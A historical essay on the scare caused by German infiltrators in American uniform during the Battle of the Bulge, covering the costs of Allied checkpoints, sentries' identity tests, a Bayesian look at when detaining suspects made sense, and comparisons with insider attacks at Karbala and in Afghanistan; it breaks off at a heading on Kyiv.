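The jump took place before dawn on 17 December and went badly wrong. Most of the pilots had come straight from flying school, and 70 per cent were not qualified on the transport plane they flew. The wind was much stronger than the official forecast. According to Jarkowsky, only 35 of the 106 aircraft dropped their men over the Hohes Venn, and only ten dropped them on or near the target. At least ten others dropped theirs around Bonn, more than 100 kilometres away.

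By five in the morning Heydte had 25 men at the crossroads, and by evening he had about 300, with no heavy weapons and no working radio. He hid in the forest and counted the convoys he was supposed to stop, but could not report them to anyone. On the 19th he gave up and started back towards the German lines. About 150 of his men reached them. Heydte, with a broken arm and frostbitten feet, surrendered at Monschau.

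The bad drop made the force look much bigger than it was, because American commanders took reports of parachutes in many places for several separate landings. The Germans had also dropped about 300 dummies, which Cole calls about the most successful feature of the whole operation. Far to the north, in Ninth Army's area, a CIC team helped round up 24 paratroopers. Schulz told his interrogators to expect a parachute regiment at Liège, and by 20 December the CIC was investigating reports of landings that had never happened.

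People soon saw paratroopers and impostors as a single threat. In Georgia Journeys' *The Battle of the Bulge*, an oral history, a Black American veteran recalls his driver describing the excitement around Third Army's headquarters, where people believed that German paratroopers and others in American uniform were all around them.

VIII Corps alerted three groups of engineers to deal with airborne landings. Cole's source is the corps journal for 16 December, and if that date is right, the alert came before the German paratroopers had taken off.

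### What the checks cost

The surviving figures are patchy, and most come from people who took part in the hunt or from later writers.

| Cost | Extent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the Meuse | Posts at the crossings from Givet to Visé, day and night | EUCMH's CIC history; no count of people stopped |
| Roadblocks around Paris | 43 | EUCMH's CIC history; the U.S. Army Intelligence Center of Excellence repeats it with "reportedly" |
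| Suspended communications | Liège and Namur, by 20 December | EUCMH's CIC history; no duration |
| Generals held up | Bradley three times, Clarke once, Montgomery perhaps once | Jarkowsky, from Bradley's memoirs and later books |
| Eisenhower under heavy guard | About nine days, until 29 December | U.S. Army Intelligence Center of Excellence |
| Innocent people detained | One group of 4 and one of 48 | EUCMH's CIC history; examples, not a total |
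| Soldiers killed by their own side | 2 on 20 December; 2 on 2 January, doubtful | Jarkowsky |

The Meuse line probably took the most men. The CIC pulled its teams back from the frontier to the river, where they worked with military police, combat troops, 45 military interpreters and seven British security sections. They checked every soldier's papers, stopped nearly all civilian traffic, closed the ferries and ran a small interrogation centre at each bridge. Later they added a second line from Huy to Tienen to protect the approaches to Brussels and Antwerp.

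But the Allies would have needed much of this even if the Germans had disguised no soldiers. Roadblocks and travel controls were already in place behind the front in early December, and the offensive drove crowds of refugees onto roads that the army needed. The men at the Meuse posts held the refugees back, questioned them and sent them south out of the way.

The suspension of communications at Liège and Namur is easier to connect to the scare, because it followed numerous reports of suspicious telephone calls. The Allied censorship group and the supreme headquarters' mission to Belgium were among those that asked for it. Their involvement suggests that it applied mainly to civilian lines, and the army could hardly have fought without telephones around its main supply centre. Even so, the Allies themselves suspended communications in two cities, whereas the only evidence that the Germans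 cut a major cable is their own claim.

In Paris, agents watched the two cafés around the clock, and police raids and identity checks kept civilians off the streets. The Auckland Star also reported a curfew. On Christmas Eve, German aircraft dropped weather instruments over the city. The authorities thought a parachute attack was about to begin, and military police arrested hundreds of people. The newspaper adds that armoured cars fired on vehicles that had ignored roadblocks, causing many casualties. This would make Paris the deadliest part of the scare, but the report gives no number or names, and it appears beside Sheen's inflated figures.

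The stories about generals are not equally well sourced. General Omar Bradley, who commanded 12th Army Group, wrote in his memoirs that sentries stopped and questioned him three times. They let him go on each time, so he lost only minutes. Brigadier General Bruce Clarke's case was more serious. On 20 December, while he was organising the defence of St Vith, a town under heavy attack, military police arrested him for getting a baseball question wrong. Jarkowsky takes this story from Charles Whiting, a popular writer, and does not know how long they held Clarke.

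The Montgomery story has the weakest support. The British field marshal supposedly tried to drive through an American checkpoint and had to wait several hours until someone could identify him. Jarkowsky takes this from a later book too, and gives no date or place. Montgomery took command of two American armies at noon on 20 December. If he had gone missing for several hours around then, his staff or theirs would probably have recorded it.

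Jarkowsky calls Eisenhower a virtual prisoner in his headquarters at Versailles and says his security chief forbade him to leave. Eisenhower's naval aide, Harry Butcher, gives a less dramatic account in his diary, which EUCMH quotes. Eisenhower travelled between his house and office with an armed guard in a jeep, and on 22 December he went for a walk in the snow, which alarmed his security officers. Meanwhile, Baldwin Smith, a lieutenant colonel who looked very much like Eisenhower, rode to headquarters and back each day as a decoy.

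A whole battalion guarded the headquarters. Eisenhower complained in his memoirs that if he ignored the restrictions, the security men used more troops to protect him. The main loss was that he could not visit the front during the worst days of the battle. It is hard to say what difference a visit would have made.

### Deaths by friendly fire

Jarkowsky writes that nervous troops killed "numerous" Americans they mistook for infiltrators, but he describes only two incidents. On 20 December an engineer patrol killed two American soldiers near Bellevue, Belgium. On 2 January an armoured force from the 6th Armored Division fired on men of the 35th Infantry Division near Wardin, outside Bastogne, killing two and wounding several.

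This scare probably did not cause the January deaths. Skorzeny's last team had crossed the lines two weeks before, and security around Eisenhower had already eased. Jarkowsky calls the shooting a case of mistaken identity, but nothing in his description suggests that the tank crews took the soldiers for Germans in American uniform. The crews may just have expected the enemy there and assumed that the soldiers they saw were the enemy.

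American troops had killed one another by mistake before anyone worried about Skorzeny. *29 October 1944*, a web page about the 7th Armored Division, lists three men killed by friendly fire on that date, though its compiler is unsure whether one of them died that way.

The deaths at Bellevue are much easier to attribute to the scare because they came at its height, but Jarkowsky doesn't explain why the patrol fired. He thinks other such deaths went unreported or unrecognised. That is quite possible, but the evidence reasonably supports a count of only two.

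The veteran in Georgia Journeys described a near miss whose cause is just as hard to determine. He and three other engineers were driving at night from the direction of Bastogne when a sergeant guarding a bridge stopped them, his men's guns trained on the road. The sergeant had heard that the Germans had surrounded Bastogne and no more Americans could get out, so he assumed that anyone on that road was the enemy. He held his fire only because there was nothing behind the vehicle and he thought he could still stop it closer to the bridge. Rumours of disguised Germans may have made him more suspicious, but he could have made the same mistake without them.

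### Whether the controls worked

In the closing part of EUCMH's CIC history, the historians write that the German deception failed because interrogators quickly passed on what they learned from prisoners, and the guards at roadblocks used it. The capture of Schulz's team close to a large Meuse bridge is good evidence for this. His men knew the password, but the military policeman kept asking questions, and a search of the jeep turned up German weapons and explosives.

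But this gives American sentries too much credit for the failure of Operation Greif, since they had nothing to do with the traffic jams that held up the brigade. If Skorzeny's figures are right, 36 of the 44 infiltrators also got back to their own side. Several teams crossed in the first two days, before the controls were fully in place, so their escape is weak evidence of how well the later checks worked. It does mean that many of the men were already home when the hunt was most intense.

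The guards also caught many other people. After the arrests at Aywaille, the same CIC detachment picked up three Belgians who owned pieces of American uniform and a German who said he was a deserter, but all four turned out to be of no interest. At a control post near Wintringen, agents held 48 people before clearing them. The CIC historians comment that the corps could not be concerned about such inconvenience.

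Some arrests did catch real enemies who were not impostors of the kind Skorzeny sent. At Namur, agents screening Polish refugees found three German soldiers and a German civilian among them. Finding these men should count as a benefit of the controls, even though the agents had not been looking for them.

### Was suspicion the largest effect?

Jarkowsky calls confusion and panic the greatest contribution of the disguised teams and says that their effect was out of all proportion to their numbers. The teams did little direct damage. They sent one regiment to the wrong town for part of a day and may have cut a telephone cable.

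Nobody seems to have measured the total delay the checkpoints caused. None of these accounts gives the number of vehicles stopped or the average wait, and none names a convoy that reached the front late because of a checkpoint. Bradley wrote that half a million American soldiers "played cat and mouse with each other", but he was describing a mood rather than reporting a count.

The checks almost certainly took more of the soldiers' time in total than the misdirection of the 16th Infantry did. An American infantry regiment had about 3,000 men, so if the detour delayed the 16th by five hours, which is a guess, the regiment lost about 15,000 man-hours. Half a million soldiers would lose more than that if each of them waited two minutes, once. But an hour that a regiment loses on its way to a gap in the front matters more than the same number of man-hours spread over thousands of truck drivers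 in the rear.

The comparison with Operation Stösser gives less support to Jarkowsky's claim. One combat command of the 3rd Armored Division, a force of brigade size, stayed around Eupen from 17 to 20 December to guard against the paratroopers while the rest of the division went south to fight. The 18th Infantry Regiment also spent several days hunting them. Jarkowsky estimates that Heydte's 1,000 men tied down five times their number. If that means 5,000 men for four days, the total is 480,000 man-hours. Each of Bradley's half a million soldiers would have had to spend nearly an hour at checkpoints to match that. This is possible over two weeks, but there is no evidence for it.

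These troops were looking for German soldiers who had in fact landed behind them, so most of the time they spent was not due to suspicion of their own side. Jarkowsky says that Stösser may have made one of the greatest tangible contributions to the German campaign. Cole disagrees and puts its tactical effect at "almost nil", though he admits that American commanders sent troops on fruitless searches. Cole is judging the paratroopers' failure to block the road, while Jarkowsky is pointing to the two strong units that were missing from the front. Both are right on these facts, but Jarkowsky does not show that the front suffered from the units' absence, and First Army stopped the main German thrust in the north without them.

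Suspicion was probably the largest effect of the disguised teams, mainly because they achieved so little else. It was not clearly the largest effect of German operations behind the lines as a whole, and it did not decide the battle. Jarkowsky writes of "profound effects" on an entire army, but he concedes that the arrests, delays and shootings had limited significance and that none changed the battle's course.

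## How sentries tried to tell friends from impostors

A sentry who stopped a jeep in the Ardennes had a minute or two to decide whether the men in it were Americans. Their uniforms and vehicle were American, and usually their papers were too, so he needed to find something else that only a genuine American soldier would have. He could ask for the password, read their documents, quiz them about baseball, search the jeep or find someone who knew them. Germans got past some of these checks, and a genuine American could fail any of them.

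### Passwords

American troops used a new password each day. A man who knew it had probably been in touch with an American unit in the last few hours. That was useful evidence, but it did not prove which army he belonged to.

The three men at Aywaille had had no such contact. According to EUCMH's CIC history, they had two portable radios, American rations and fairly complete identity papers, but they had crossed the front only half an hour earlier and did not know the password for 18 December. Pernass, the driver, later claimed that he could have avoided the military police but let them catch him because he wanted the Americans to win. He was facing a death sentence, so he had good reason to say this whether or not it was true.

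Schulz's team did better the following night. When the military policeman at the Meuse bridge asked for the password, the officer beside the driver correctly answered "Stamp". None of the accounts explains how he knew it. He may have got it from a prisoner or overheard another driver give it at an earlier roadblock.

Genuine soldiers failed the password check when they lost touch with their units, as many did after 16 December. On 17 December, eight of the CIC's own agents, attached to the 99th Infantry Division, woke to gunfire and soon found German tanks in front of their house. They fled out of the back, and two of them later tried to surrender to approaching soldiers who turned out to be from the US 1st Infantry Division. If a sentry had stopped these agents that night, they could hardly have known the new password.

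### Identity papers and trip tickets

An identity card shows that an army issued it to somebody, but not that the person carrying it is its owner. Cole writes in the Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes* that the Germans hastily collected Allied identification papers at the front and sent them to Skorzeny, so they did not have to forge every card. A sentry could not catch an impostor by looking for flaws in a captured card, because the card was genuine.

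A sentry had a better chance of catching an impostor if he compared one document with another. An unsigned account on the website Weapons and Warfare describes a German caught on a Meuse bridge with the identity card of a Captain Cecil Dryer and the dog tags of a Private Richard Bumgardner. The other details match Schulz's team, though the CIC historians do not mention the two names. According to Jarkowsky, all the disguised men claimed to belong to the US 5th Armored Division. After catching one team, the Americans could have treated that division's name as a warning sign, but they would then have suspected thousands of its real members.

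According to a popular story, genuine American identity cards were misprinted with the word "indentification", and a German forger gave his work away by correcting the error. The writer Paul Fussell suggested this without citing a specific card or prisoner. The story remains unproven, and nothing in the accounts of the two captures supports it.

A soldier who had lost his papers in the retreat risked interrogation. The CIC detachment of the 82nd Airborne Division reported that it interrogated all men in American uniform who could not produce positive identification.

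The military policeman at the Meuse bridge caught Schulz's team by asking for their jeep's trip ticket, a form that authorised a military vehicle to make a particular journey. The men had given the right password, but they offered him several tickets, all blank. Jarkowsky gives a shorter version in which they had no valid ticket, which is consistent with this.

The blank trip tickets were probably genuine or very good copies. But the Germans had no real journey to write on them, because no American unit had sent the jeep or given it a reason to be at that bridge at eleven at night. They could have invented a journey, and filling in a single ticket beforehand might have got them across. But a trip ticket names other people who can confirm or deny the story, so a sentry with a telephone could have checked even a completed one. The test was weak because genuine drivers also lacked tickets when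 they fled an attack or left on an urgent errand.

### Questions only an American could answer

The best-known check was the trivia question. Sentries asked about state capitals, baseball, film stars and comic strips, because an American would have picked up the answers in childhood and a German could not learn them all in a few weeks. Sentries also made up their own questions, so the Germans could not prepare as they could for a fixed list.

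Some of Skorzeny's men had learned the answers the same way Americans had. Jarkowsky writes that most of those chosen for the Stielau company were sailors who had served in the American merchant marine, and some were German-Americans who had lived in the United States. Such a man might well have known more about baseball than the American Brigadier General Clarke, who put the Chicago Cubs in the wrong league.

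The questions also worked only if the sentry knew the answer. According to a second EUCMH article, a soldier asked General Bradley for the capital of Illinois, and Bradley correctly said Springfield. The soldier insisted that it was Chicago, so he would have passed a German who simply guessed the state's biggest city. The military writer Don Hollway tells the same story about Massachusetts, but Chicago makes little sense as the sentry's answer there. Massachusetts also has a city called Springfield, which may explain the mix-up.

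Forrest Pogue, an army historian from Kentucky, allowed for this kind of mistake. Weapons and Warfare reports that when a sentry asked him for his state's capital, he said it was Frankfort, "but you may think it is Louisville." Knowing the usual American error as well as the correct answer was better evidence that he was American than knowing the correct answer alone.

Other sentries tested pronunciation by asking men to say "wreath", "writhe" and "with nothing", since German speakers often struggle with the English *th*. An intelligence report also advised that few Germans could say "Chicago" properly. These tests were harder for Americans who had grown up speaking another language. EUCMH notes that many CIC agents were immigrants or refugees, especially from Germany and Austria, and that agents usually wore uniforms without distinctive insignia. Some of the men leading the hunt for impostors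 would therefore have looked and sounded suspicious to American sentries. The photographer Robert Capa, who had a Hungarian accent, was arrested after he could not name the capital of Nebraska.

Neither of the two well-documented captures depended on a trivia question or an accent. Hollway says one team gave itself away by asking for "petrol" instead of "gas", and another by claiming to be from E Company of the 14th Cavalry, although American cavalry regiments had troops rather than companies. He says Americans shot everyone in the second team, which is hard to reconcile with Jarkowsky's list of the eight missing infiltrators, only one of whom died in a shooting.

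### Searches and people who could vouch

Searches produced the strongest evidence. At Aywaille the Americans found German pay books, a German pistol, six German grenades and two German-made copies of the British Sten gun. The men wore German uniforms under their American ones, and none had a field jacket. Schulz's men had swastika armbands under their jackets, and weapons and explosives in their jeep. Its white markings were correct but roughly done, in fresh paint.

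An infiltrator could pass a search only by leaving incriminating items behind, which his mission made difficult. A team sent to blow up a bridge needed explosives, and armbands and German uniforms helped the men identify themselves when they returned to their own side. But genuine soldiers also picked up enemy equipment, and one American captain was reportedly detained for a week because he was wearing German boots. Searching also took much longer than asking a question, so sentries could not search every jeep without blocking the road.

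Hollway mentions a quicker check, which was to count the men in a jeep. He says American jeeps rarely carried more than two men and regulations forbade more than three, so a full jeep looked odd. Schulz's jeep held four men and the one at Aywaille held three. But genuine soldiers sometimes travelled in fours too, like the engineers a nervous sergeant nearly shot on the road from Bastogne.

The most reliable check was to find someone who knew the man, since no training could give a German an American comrade who remembered him. But few sentries had met the people they stopped. According to the second EUCMH article, military police held Clarke for about five hours until somebody identified him to their satisfaction. The guards needed someone who knew Clarke and whom they trusted. A private named Mike Klimick had seen Clarke before and realised their mistake, but apparently could do nothing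 about it.

A famous person could get past a sentry without knowing the answer to his question. When a sentry asked the actor David Niven, then a British officer, who had won the 1940 World Series, Niven said he had no idea but had made a film with Ginger Rogers in 1938.

An infiltrator could also get past sentries by following a group they trusted. The guards who let the Huy team through behind a retreating convoy presumably accepted the convoy as American and assumed that the last jeep belonged to it.

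### How the disguised men identified themselves to Germans

A better disguise made German troops more likely to shoot the men wearing it. On 12 December Skorzeny briefed the assembled German commanders on how to recognise his men. Jarkowsky lists the recognition signals.

| Where | Signal |
|---|---|
| Men, by day | Helmet off, or a tap on the helmet; second shirt button undone; pink or blue scarf |
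| Men, at night | Blue flashlight in the left hand as a challenge, red flashlight as the reply |
| All vehicles | Small yellow triangle on the rear |
| Jeeps | C, D, X, Y or Z in white on the bonnet |
| Tanks | Gun pointing to the nine o'clock position |

A good signal had to be obvious to German troops without attracting the Americans' attention. It also had to be simple enough for thousands of tired infantrymen to remember, and every front-line unit had to know it before the first jeep came back. Telling more Germans about the signals made the disguised men safer from their own side, but each extra copy of the instructions increased the chance that the Americans would find one.

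The Americans found a copy of the order within hours. Stout, the 106th Infantry Division's former intelligence chief, writes in *Capture of the "Greif" Plan* (1946) that the division captured a German battalion commander near Winterspelt on the morning of 16 December and found the order in his dispatch case. His version is more convincing than the CIC historians' story of a dead officer from the 116th Panzer Division, because the translation he reproduces names the chief of staff of the 62nd Volksgrenadier Division and the commander of one of its regiments. Jarkowsky also traces the order to the 62nd. The Americans may have captured two copies.

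The Germans had forbidden written copies below division level, but the translation includes a written acknowledgement from the regimental commander, and the battalion commander then took the papers into the attack. Stout heard about the papers by telephone around noon. He told VIII Corps at 2:20 p.m., and by the next morning his report had reached First Army and the neighbouring divisions. Even then, Stout had a hard time convincing the staff of an armoured unit that the order was authentic.

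Besides the signals that First Army published, the captured papers listed a swastika flag, white flares and a partly bandaged head. American soldiers soon heard rumours of the scarves and the undone button too, though the papers mentioned neither. By then the rumour was about the top button, but Jarkowsky's list has the second, so a sentry who acted on the rumour would have checked the wrong one. Even an accurate list would have caused false alarms, because many genuine soldiers take off their helmets or have bandaged heads. Neither documented capture depended on the signals in the order.

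The signals seem to have worked quite well with German ground troops. Jarkowsky found no case of Germans killing or wounding the disguised men by mistake. But Hollway describes how Fritz Christ, a Luftwaffe private posing as Lieutenant Charles Smith of Detroit, jumped from his truck and hid in a ditch as German fighters destroyed it. Christ said nobody had told the Luftwaffe about the operation.

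### Why most of the men detained were genuine

Even a very good check will catch more genuine soldiers than impostors if the base rate, the share of impostors among everyone checked, is low enough.

Suppose 36 impostors are moving among 500,000 soldiers. By Skorzeny's count, 36 infiltrators got back to German lines, and 500,000 is Bradley's rough figure for the soldiers who were checking one another. Suppose also that sentries check everyone once and detain 90% of the impostors and 1% of the genuine soldiers. These percentages are invented for illustration, and real sentries may have done much worse.

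| | Detained | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| Genuine soldiers | 5,000 | 494,964 | 499,964 |

The sentries detain about 5,032 men, of whom 32, or about 0.6%, are impostors. The check wrongly flags only 1% of genuine soldiers, but they outnumber impostors by nearly 14,000 to one.

At two minutes per stop, checking everyone once takes about 16,700 hours. If each of the 5,000 wrongly detained men lost five hours, as Clarke reportedly did, the army would lose another 25,000 hours, plus their guards' time.

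Reducing the false alarm rate helps a lot. At a rate of 0.1%, the sentries would detain about 500 genuine soldiers, and impostors would make up 6% of the men held. Catching all 36 impostors instead of 32 would hardly change that share.

### When it makes sense to detain someone

A sentry who knows that nearly all the men he detains are innocent may still be right to detain them, depending on how bad each kind of mistake is. Detaining a genuine soldier delays him for some hours, while letting an impostor through could lose the army a bridge.

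The strength of the evidence also matters. The likelihood ratio measures it by dividing the chance of seeing the evidence if the man is an impostor by the chance of seeing it if he is genuine. In the example, sentries detain 90% of impostors and 1% of genuine soldiers, so the evidence that leads them to detain a man has a likelihood ratio of 90.

Detaining a man is worthwhile if the probability that he is an impostor, times the cost of a miss, is greater than the probability that he is genuine, times the cost of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the odds that he is an impostor are the odds before the check multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If p is the base rate, the sentry should therefore detain him when

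likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

With 36 impostors among 500,000 men, the first term is about 13,900. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 14. The evidence in the example has a ratio of 90, which is above the threshold, so the sentries should detain all 5,032 men. Detaining them causes 5,000 false alarms but avoids 32 misses, which together would be as bad as about 32,000 false alarms.

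A wrong password can justify detaining someone in one place but not in another. Suppose that 90% of impostors don't know the password. In a quiet sector where only 1% of genuine soldiers have forgotten it, a wrong answer has a ratio of 90, well above the threshold of 14. Behind a collapsing front, perhaps 20% of genuine soldiers have not heard the new password, so the ratio falls to 4.5 and the sentry should look for more evidence before detaining anyone. If he searches the jeep and finds German weapons, which perhaps 90% of impostors and 5% of genuine soldiers carry, that evidence has a ratio of 18. Multiplying the two ratios gives 81, which is enough to detain someone.

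Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Capa's accent and his ignorance of Nebraska both came from growing up in Hungary, so a sentry who counted them separately would have been far too sure that Capa was an impostor.

The threshold also changes a lot with the number of impostors and the harm they can do.

| Situation | Impostors among 500,000 | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold |
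|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 36 | 1,000 | 14 |
| Less dangerous impostors | 36 | 100 | 139 |
| Many more impostors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| One impostor left | 1 | 1,000 | 500 |

The third row is closest to what the Americans believed. They had warned their units to expect two battalions in disguise, and the prisoners from Aywaille said the brigade had 700 to 1,000 men. With a threshold below one, a sentry should detain even some men whose answers make them look slightly more like genuine soldiers than impostors. If the Americans had been right about the numbers, their harshest checks would have been reasonable. The last row is closer to the situation after Christmas, when most of the infiltrators had gone home. By then, evidence with a ratio of 90 was no longer enough to justify detaining a man, but the sentries could not have known that.

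With hindsight, we can also roughly estimate the harm from missing an infiltrator. The only well-confirmed damage was the misdirection of the 16th Infantry, which wasted, at a guess, 15,000 man-hours. Divided among Skorzeny's 44 infiltrators, that is about 340 man-hours each. If a false alarm wastes five hours, a miss is 68 times as bad, and the threshold is about 200. Detaining men on evidence with a ratio of 90 would then have done more harm than good. If the sentries could clear a man in one hour, the threshold would fall to about 41 and the same detentions would be worthwhile.

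But this rule applies only to a man the sentry has already stopped. In the one-hour case, catching 32 impostors saves about 11,000 man-hours and false alarms waste 5,000, for a net gain of 6,000. Stopping everyone takes 16,700. On the confirmed damage alone, checking the whole army even once would have been a waste of time. The Americans were guarding against much worse, though, such as the loss of a Meuse bridge, and checkpoints may also have discouraged infiltrators from doing more. The Americans could also save time by checking fewer people. Impostors were probably a larger share of the traffic at a bridge the Germans needed, and could do more damage there, so the case for stopping every jeep was much stronger at such a bridge than on a road in the rear.

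If the sentry is deciding whether to shoot, and killing a genuine soldier is as bad as missing an impostor, the threshold in the example rises from 14 to about 13,900. A wrong password or a rude answer is far weaker evidence than that. Yet Weapons and Warfare reports that an army doctor was shot in the stomach after he swore at a sentry and told him to get out of the way.

Sentries also had their own reasons to be stricter than the army needed. Infiltrators were rumoured to carry acid to throw in the faces of guards who questioned them, so a sentry who missed one might be hurt. He would probably also get the blame if a bridge blew up. A false alarm did him little harm, because the detained man and his unit were the ones who lost time.

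## Disguised attackers and turned soldiers in later wars

The men of Operation Greif did little direct damage, and the Allies probably lost more time looking for them than to anything they did. Three later cases, each with a different kind of enemy, give a rough test of whether that is usual. At Karbala in 2007, gunmen posed as Americans and probably had help from inside. In Afghanistan, the killers were real soldiers and policemen. Around Kyiv in 2022, Ukrainians searched for Russian saboteurs whose number is still unknown.

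### The convoy at Karbala

On the evening of 20 January 2007, gunmen drove into a government compound in Karbala, a Shia holy city that had been one of the safest in Iraq for American troops. About thirty American soldiers were staying there to work with the Iraqi police. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Karbala Attackers Used U.S. Army-Styled Uniforms to Gain Access* (2007), about a dozen men arrived in at least five sport utility vehicles, wearing American-style combat uniforms and carrying American-type weapons. They killed one soldier, wounded three, destroyed three Humvees and drove off with four captives, all of whom they shot. The attack took five minutes, according to Time's *An Ambush in Karbala*.

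The disguise first had to fool Iraqi guards. Iraqi officials told the Associated Press that soldiers at a checkpoint on the edge of the city waved the convoy through because of its black Suburbans, its uniforms and its English-speaking passengers. The guards then radioed the compound that the convoy was coming, which helped the gunmen seem legitimate at the next gate. There, the gunmen told the police in English to lay down their weapons and step aside, and the police did.

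The army's own investigators concluded that Iraqi police had colluded in the attack, according to *Iraqi police Assisted Gunmen* (Zoroya, 2007). Gregg Zoroya of USA Today had obtained their report, which they finished on 27 February. The police disappeared from the compound just before the shooting, somebody left a back gate unlocked, and the gunmen knew where to find the American officers, which a good disguise does not explain. The investigators also thought that some of the attackers had been waiting inside. One survivor had seen a gunman in Iraqi army fatigues, which the police sometimes wore too.

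The evidence of collusion is strong but circumstantial. A second Time article quotes a more cautious sentence from the same report, which mentions only "indicators" that the police and the attackers had exchanged information. When Time wrote about the case that summer, nobody had charged any of the policemen present. Some of them said they had held their fire because the attackers wore American uniforms. That may be true, or guilty men may have used the disguise as an excuse. Karbala was an attack by impostors, probably with help from turned policemen.

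The investigators recommended closed-circuit cameras, alarms that an overrun outpost could use to signal its headquarters, and a rule that every arriving convoy must identify itself. Neither Zoroya nor Time reports that the army adopted any of these measures. The identification rule might have stopped the convoy at the edge of the city, where the guards seem to have been fooled. It would have helped much less at the compound, where the policemen checking papers would have been the same ones the investigators suspected. Cameras and alarms controlled by Americans would not have depended on those policemen.

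The Americans never resumed working with the police in Karbala, but they had already planned to leave by the spring, so they lost at most a few months' work at one site. In Baghdad, the number of outposts they shared with Iraqi forces rose from 10 in February to 65 by the summer. One lieutenant who survived the attack still had to visit a police commander whom the investigators suspected, and his men assumed on every visit that enemy militiamen were around them. Suspicion made this work more unpleasant but did not stop it. The five deaths were a much greater loss than the harm from any known precaution.

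Anthony Cordesman, a military analyst, told Zoroya that infiltration is a problem whenever an army works closely with local forces, citing Vietnam and Korea. A few years later, infiltration became one of the coalition's main causes of death in Afghanistan.

### Afghan soldiers and police who killed their partners

By 2012 the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan, was preparing to hand the war over to the Afghan army and police. Its troops lived and patrolled with the Afghans they were training, and some of those Afghans shot them. Soldiers called these "green-on-blue" attacks, from the military colour codes for partner forces (green) and one's own (blue). The attacks became much more frequent in two years.

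| Year | Attacks | Coalition troops killed | Share of coalition deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 20 | 2% |
| 2011 | 21 | 35 | 6% |
| 2012 | 36 by 17 September | 51 by 17 September | 15% |

The 2010 and 2011 figures for attacks and deaths come from MERIP (2012), a Middle East research group, and those for 2012 from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Green on Blue Scourge*. The shares come from Long War Journal's *Green-on-blue attacks in Afghanistan* (2012). Other counts put the 2012 share higher. The Independent's *US military blames many Afghan insider attacks on personal causes* gives 21% up to 13 October, but counts only combat deaths. *Green on Blue Attacks Are Only a Small Part of the Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that such attacks caused 15 of the coalition's 53 deaths in August alone. CSIS still considered the numbers very limited and thought the headlines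 distracted from worse problems in the war.

Pentagon figures support neither the Taliban's routine claim that the killers were its infiltrators nor the Afghan government's claim that foreign spy agencies were to blame. The figures, reported in *Many insider attacks in Afghanistan stem from personal motives, data suggest*, cover 79 attacks from May 2007 to September 2012. Investigators attributed 38% to personal motives and suspected infiltration in only 6%. In another 14%, insurgents had persuaded a serving soldier or policeman to help them. Another 38% remained unexplained.

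NATO commanders at first said that about 90% of the attacks came from cultural differences and personal enmity. This looks too high, because the share would be only 76% even if all the unexplained attacks had personal motives. But the commanders were probably right that most of the killers had not joined up on the enemy's orders.

### What the coalition gave up to protect itself

General John Allen, ISAF's commander, said in March 2012 that coalition and Afghan forces had changed how they operated because of the killings (Parrish, 2012, *Afghans, Coalition work to avert 'insider' attacks*). Fifteen coalition members had died that way since January. In August, when the toll had reached 40, Allen told his troops to keep their weapons loaded even on base. Under a programme called Guardian Angel, one or two armed American soldiers watched the Afghans at every joint mission or meeting. According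 to MERIP, some units also built fortified rooms, which the soldiers called "Alamos", inside their bases.

A team of ten that assigns two soldiers to guard a meeting loses a fifth of its instructors until the meeting ends, even though almost all meetings would have been peaceful without guards. The guards may also have done some harm, because many of the killers acted from personal grievances, and being watched by an armed American gives an Afghan sergeant another reason to feel insulted. The Pentagon figures do not show whether this led to any attacks.

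Training and joint operations suffered more directly in September. According to a second article by Long War Journal (2012), American special operations forces suspended the training of more than 1,000 Afghan Local Police recruits on 2 September, after losing five soldiers within a week in August. The US military suspended most joint patrols on the 17th, and the next day NATO suspended most joint operations with Afghan units smaller than a battalion (about 800 men).

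Most Afghan soldiers worked beside coalition troops on patrols and other small operations. ISAF had intended to partner intensively with Afghan units, so Common Dreams (2012), a left-leaning news site, argued that the attacks had "outflanked" ISAF's whole strategy. By killing 51 people, the attackers had helped to interrupt the training of a national army.

This argument needs two qualifications. Long War Journal lists other reasons for the September order, including a major Taliban assault on Camp Bastion, a large base in Helmand province, and violent feeling over an anti-Islam film. ISAF called its measures "prudent, but temporary", and The Independent later described the suspension of patrols as temporary too. None of these accounts measures how much training the Afghans missed. The precautions clearly did a lot of harm, but it is much harder to say that they did more harm than the deaths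 of 51 soldiers, since the two losses have no common unit.

The attacks became rarer in 2013. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report confirms high toll from Afghan insider attacks in 2012* credits better vetting of recruits, a smaller American force and much tighter control of training. All three changes happened together, and a smaller force would have suffered fewer attacks even if better vetting had had no effect.

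### Why identity checks could not find the killers

Every check that American sentries used in 1944 tested whether a man belonged to their army. An Afghan policeman who was about to shoot his instructor would have passed all of them. His uniform and identity card were his own, and his unit had given him the password. He would also have passed the most reliable test of 1944, finding somebody who knew the man, because his comrades could truthfully vouch for him.

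Dangerous and harmless men are equally likely to have a valid card, so the card has a likelihood ratio of 1 and checking it does not change the odds that a man is dangerous. A better card, a fingerprint or a second document would not help, because loyal and disloyal members have equally good ones.

Vetting recruits for loyalty was more relevant to this threat than checking their identity. Afghan officials also began to spy on their own recruits (United States Institute of Peace [USIP], 2012). Spying could expose a man who met insurgents or took their money, but it was unlikely to catch someone who was loyal when he enlisted and fell into a rage two years later. Analysts in The World's *Underlying cause of Afghan green-on-blue attacks may be more complex* (2013) point to psychological trauma, which Afghans had a strict taboo against discussing. One analyst, Stewart, called vetting "completely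 unrealistic" in a force that the coalition was hurriedly assembling, often from illiterate villagers. Because very few recruits became attackers, even a decent test of loyalty would have flagged mostly loyal men.

If a turned member is someone who acts for the enemy, only some of these killers qualify. The 14% whom insurgents had persuaded clearly do. A man who shot his instructor over an insult was acting for himself, though the Taliban benefited just as much. An infiltrator who enlisted on Taliban orders was never loyal to the army. All of these men had genuine papers because the army had enrolled them, so checking papers at a gate would stop only attackers from outside its ranks.

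Guards in the Guardian Angel programme did not need to know which Afghan would turn, only to react quickly if one did. But they had to be at every meeting for as long as the partnership lasted, whereas a sentry at a checkpoint is finished with a man once he lets him through.

### Looking for saboteurs around Kyiv

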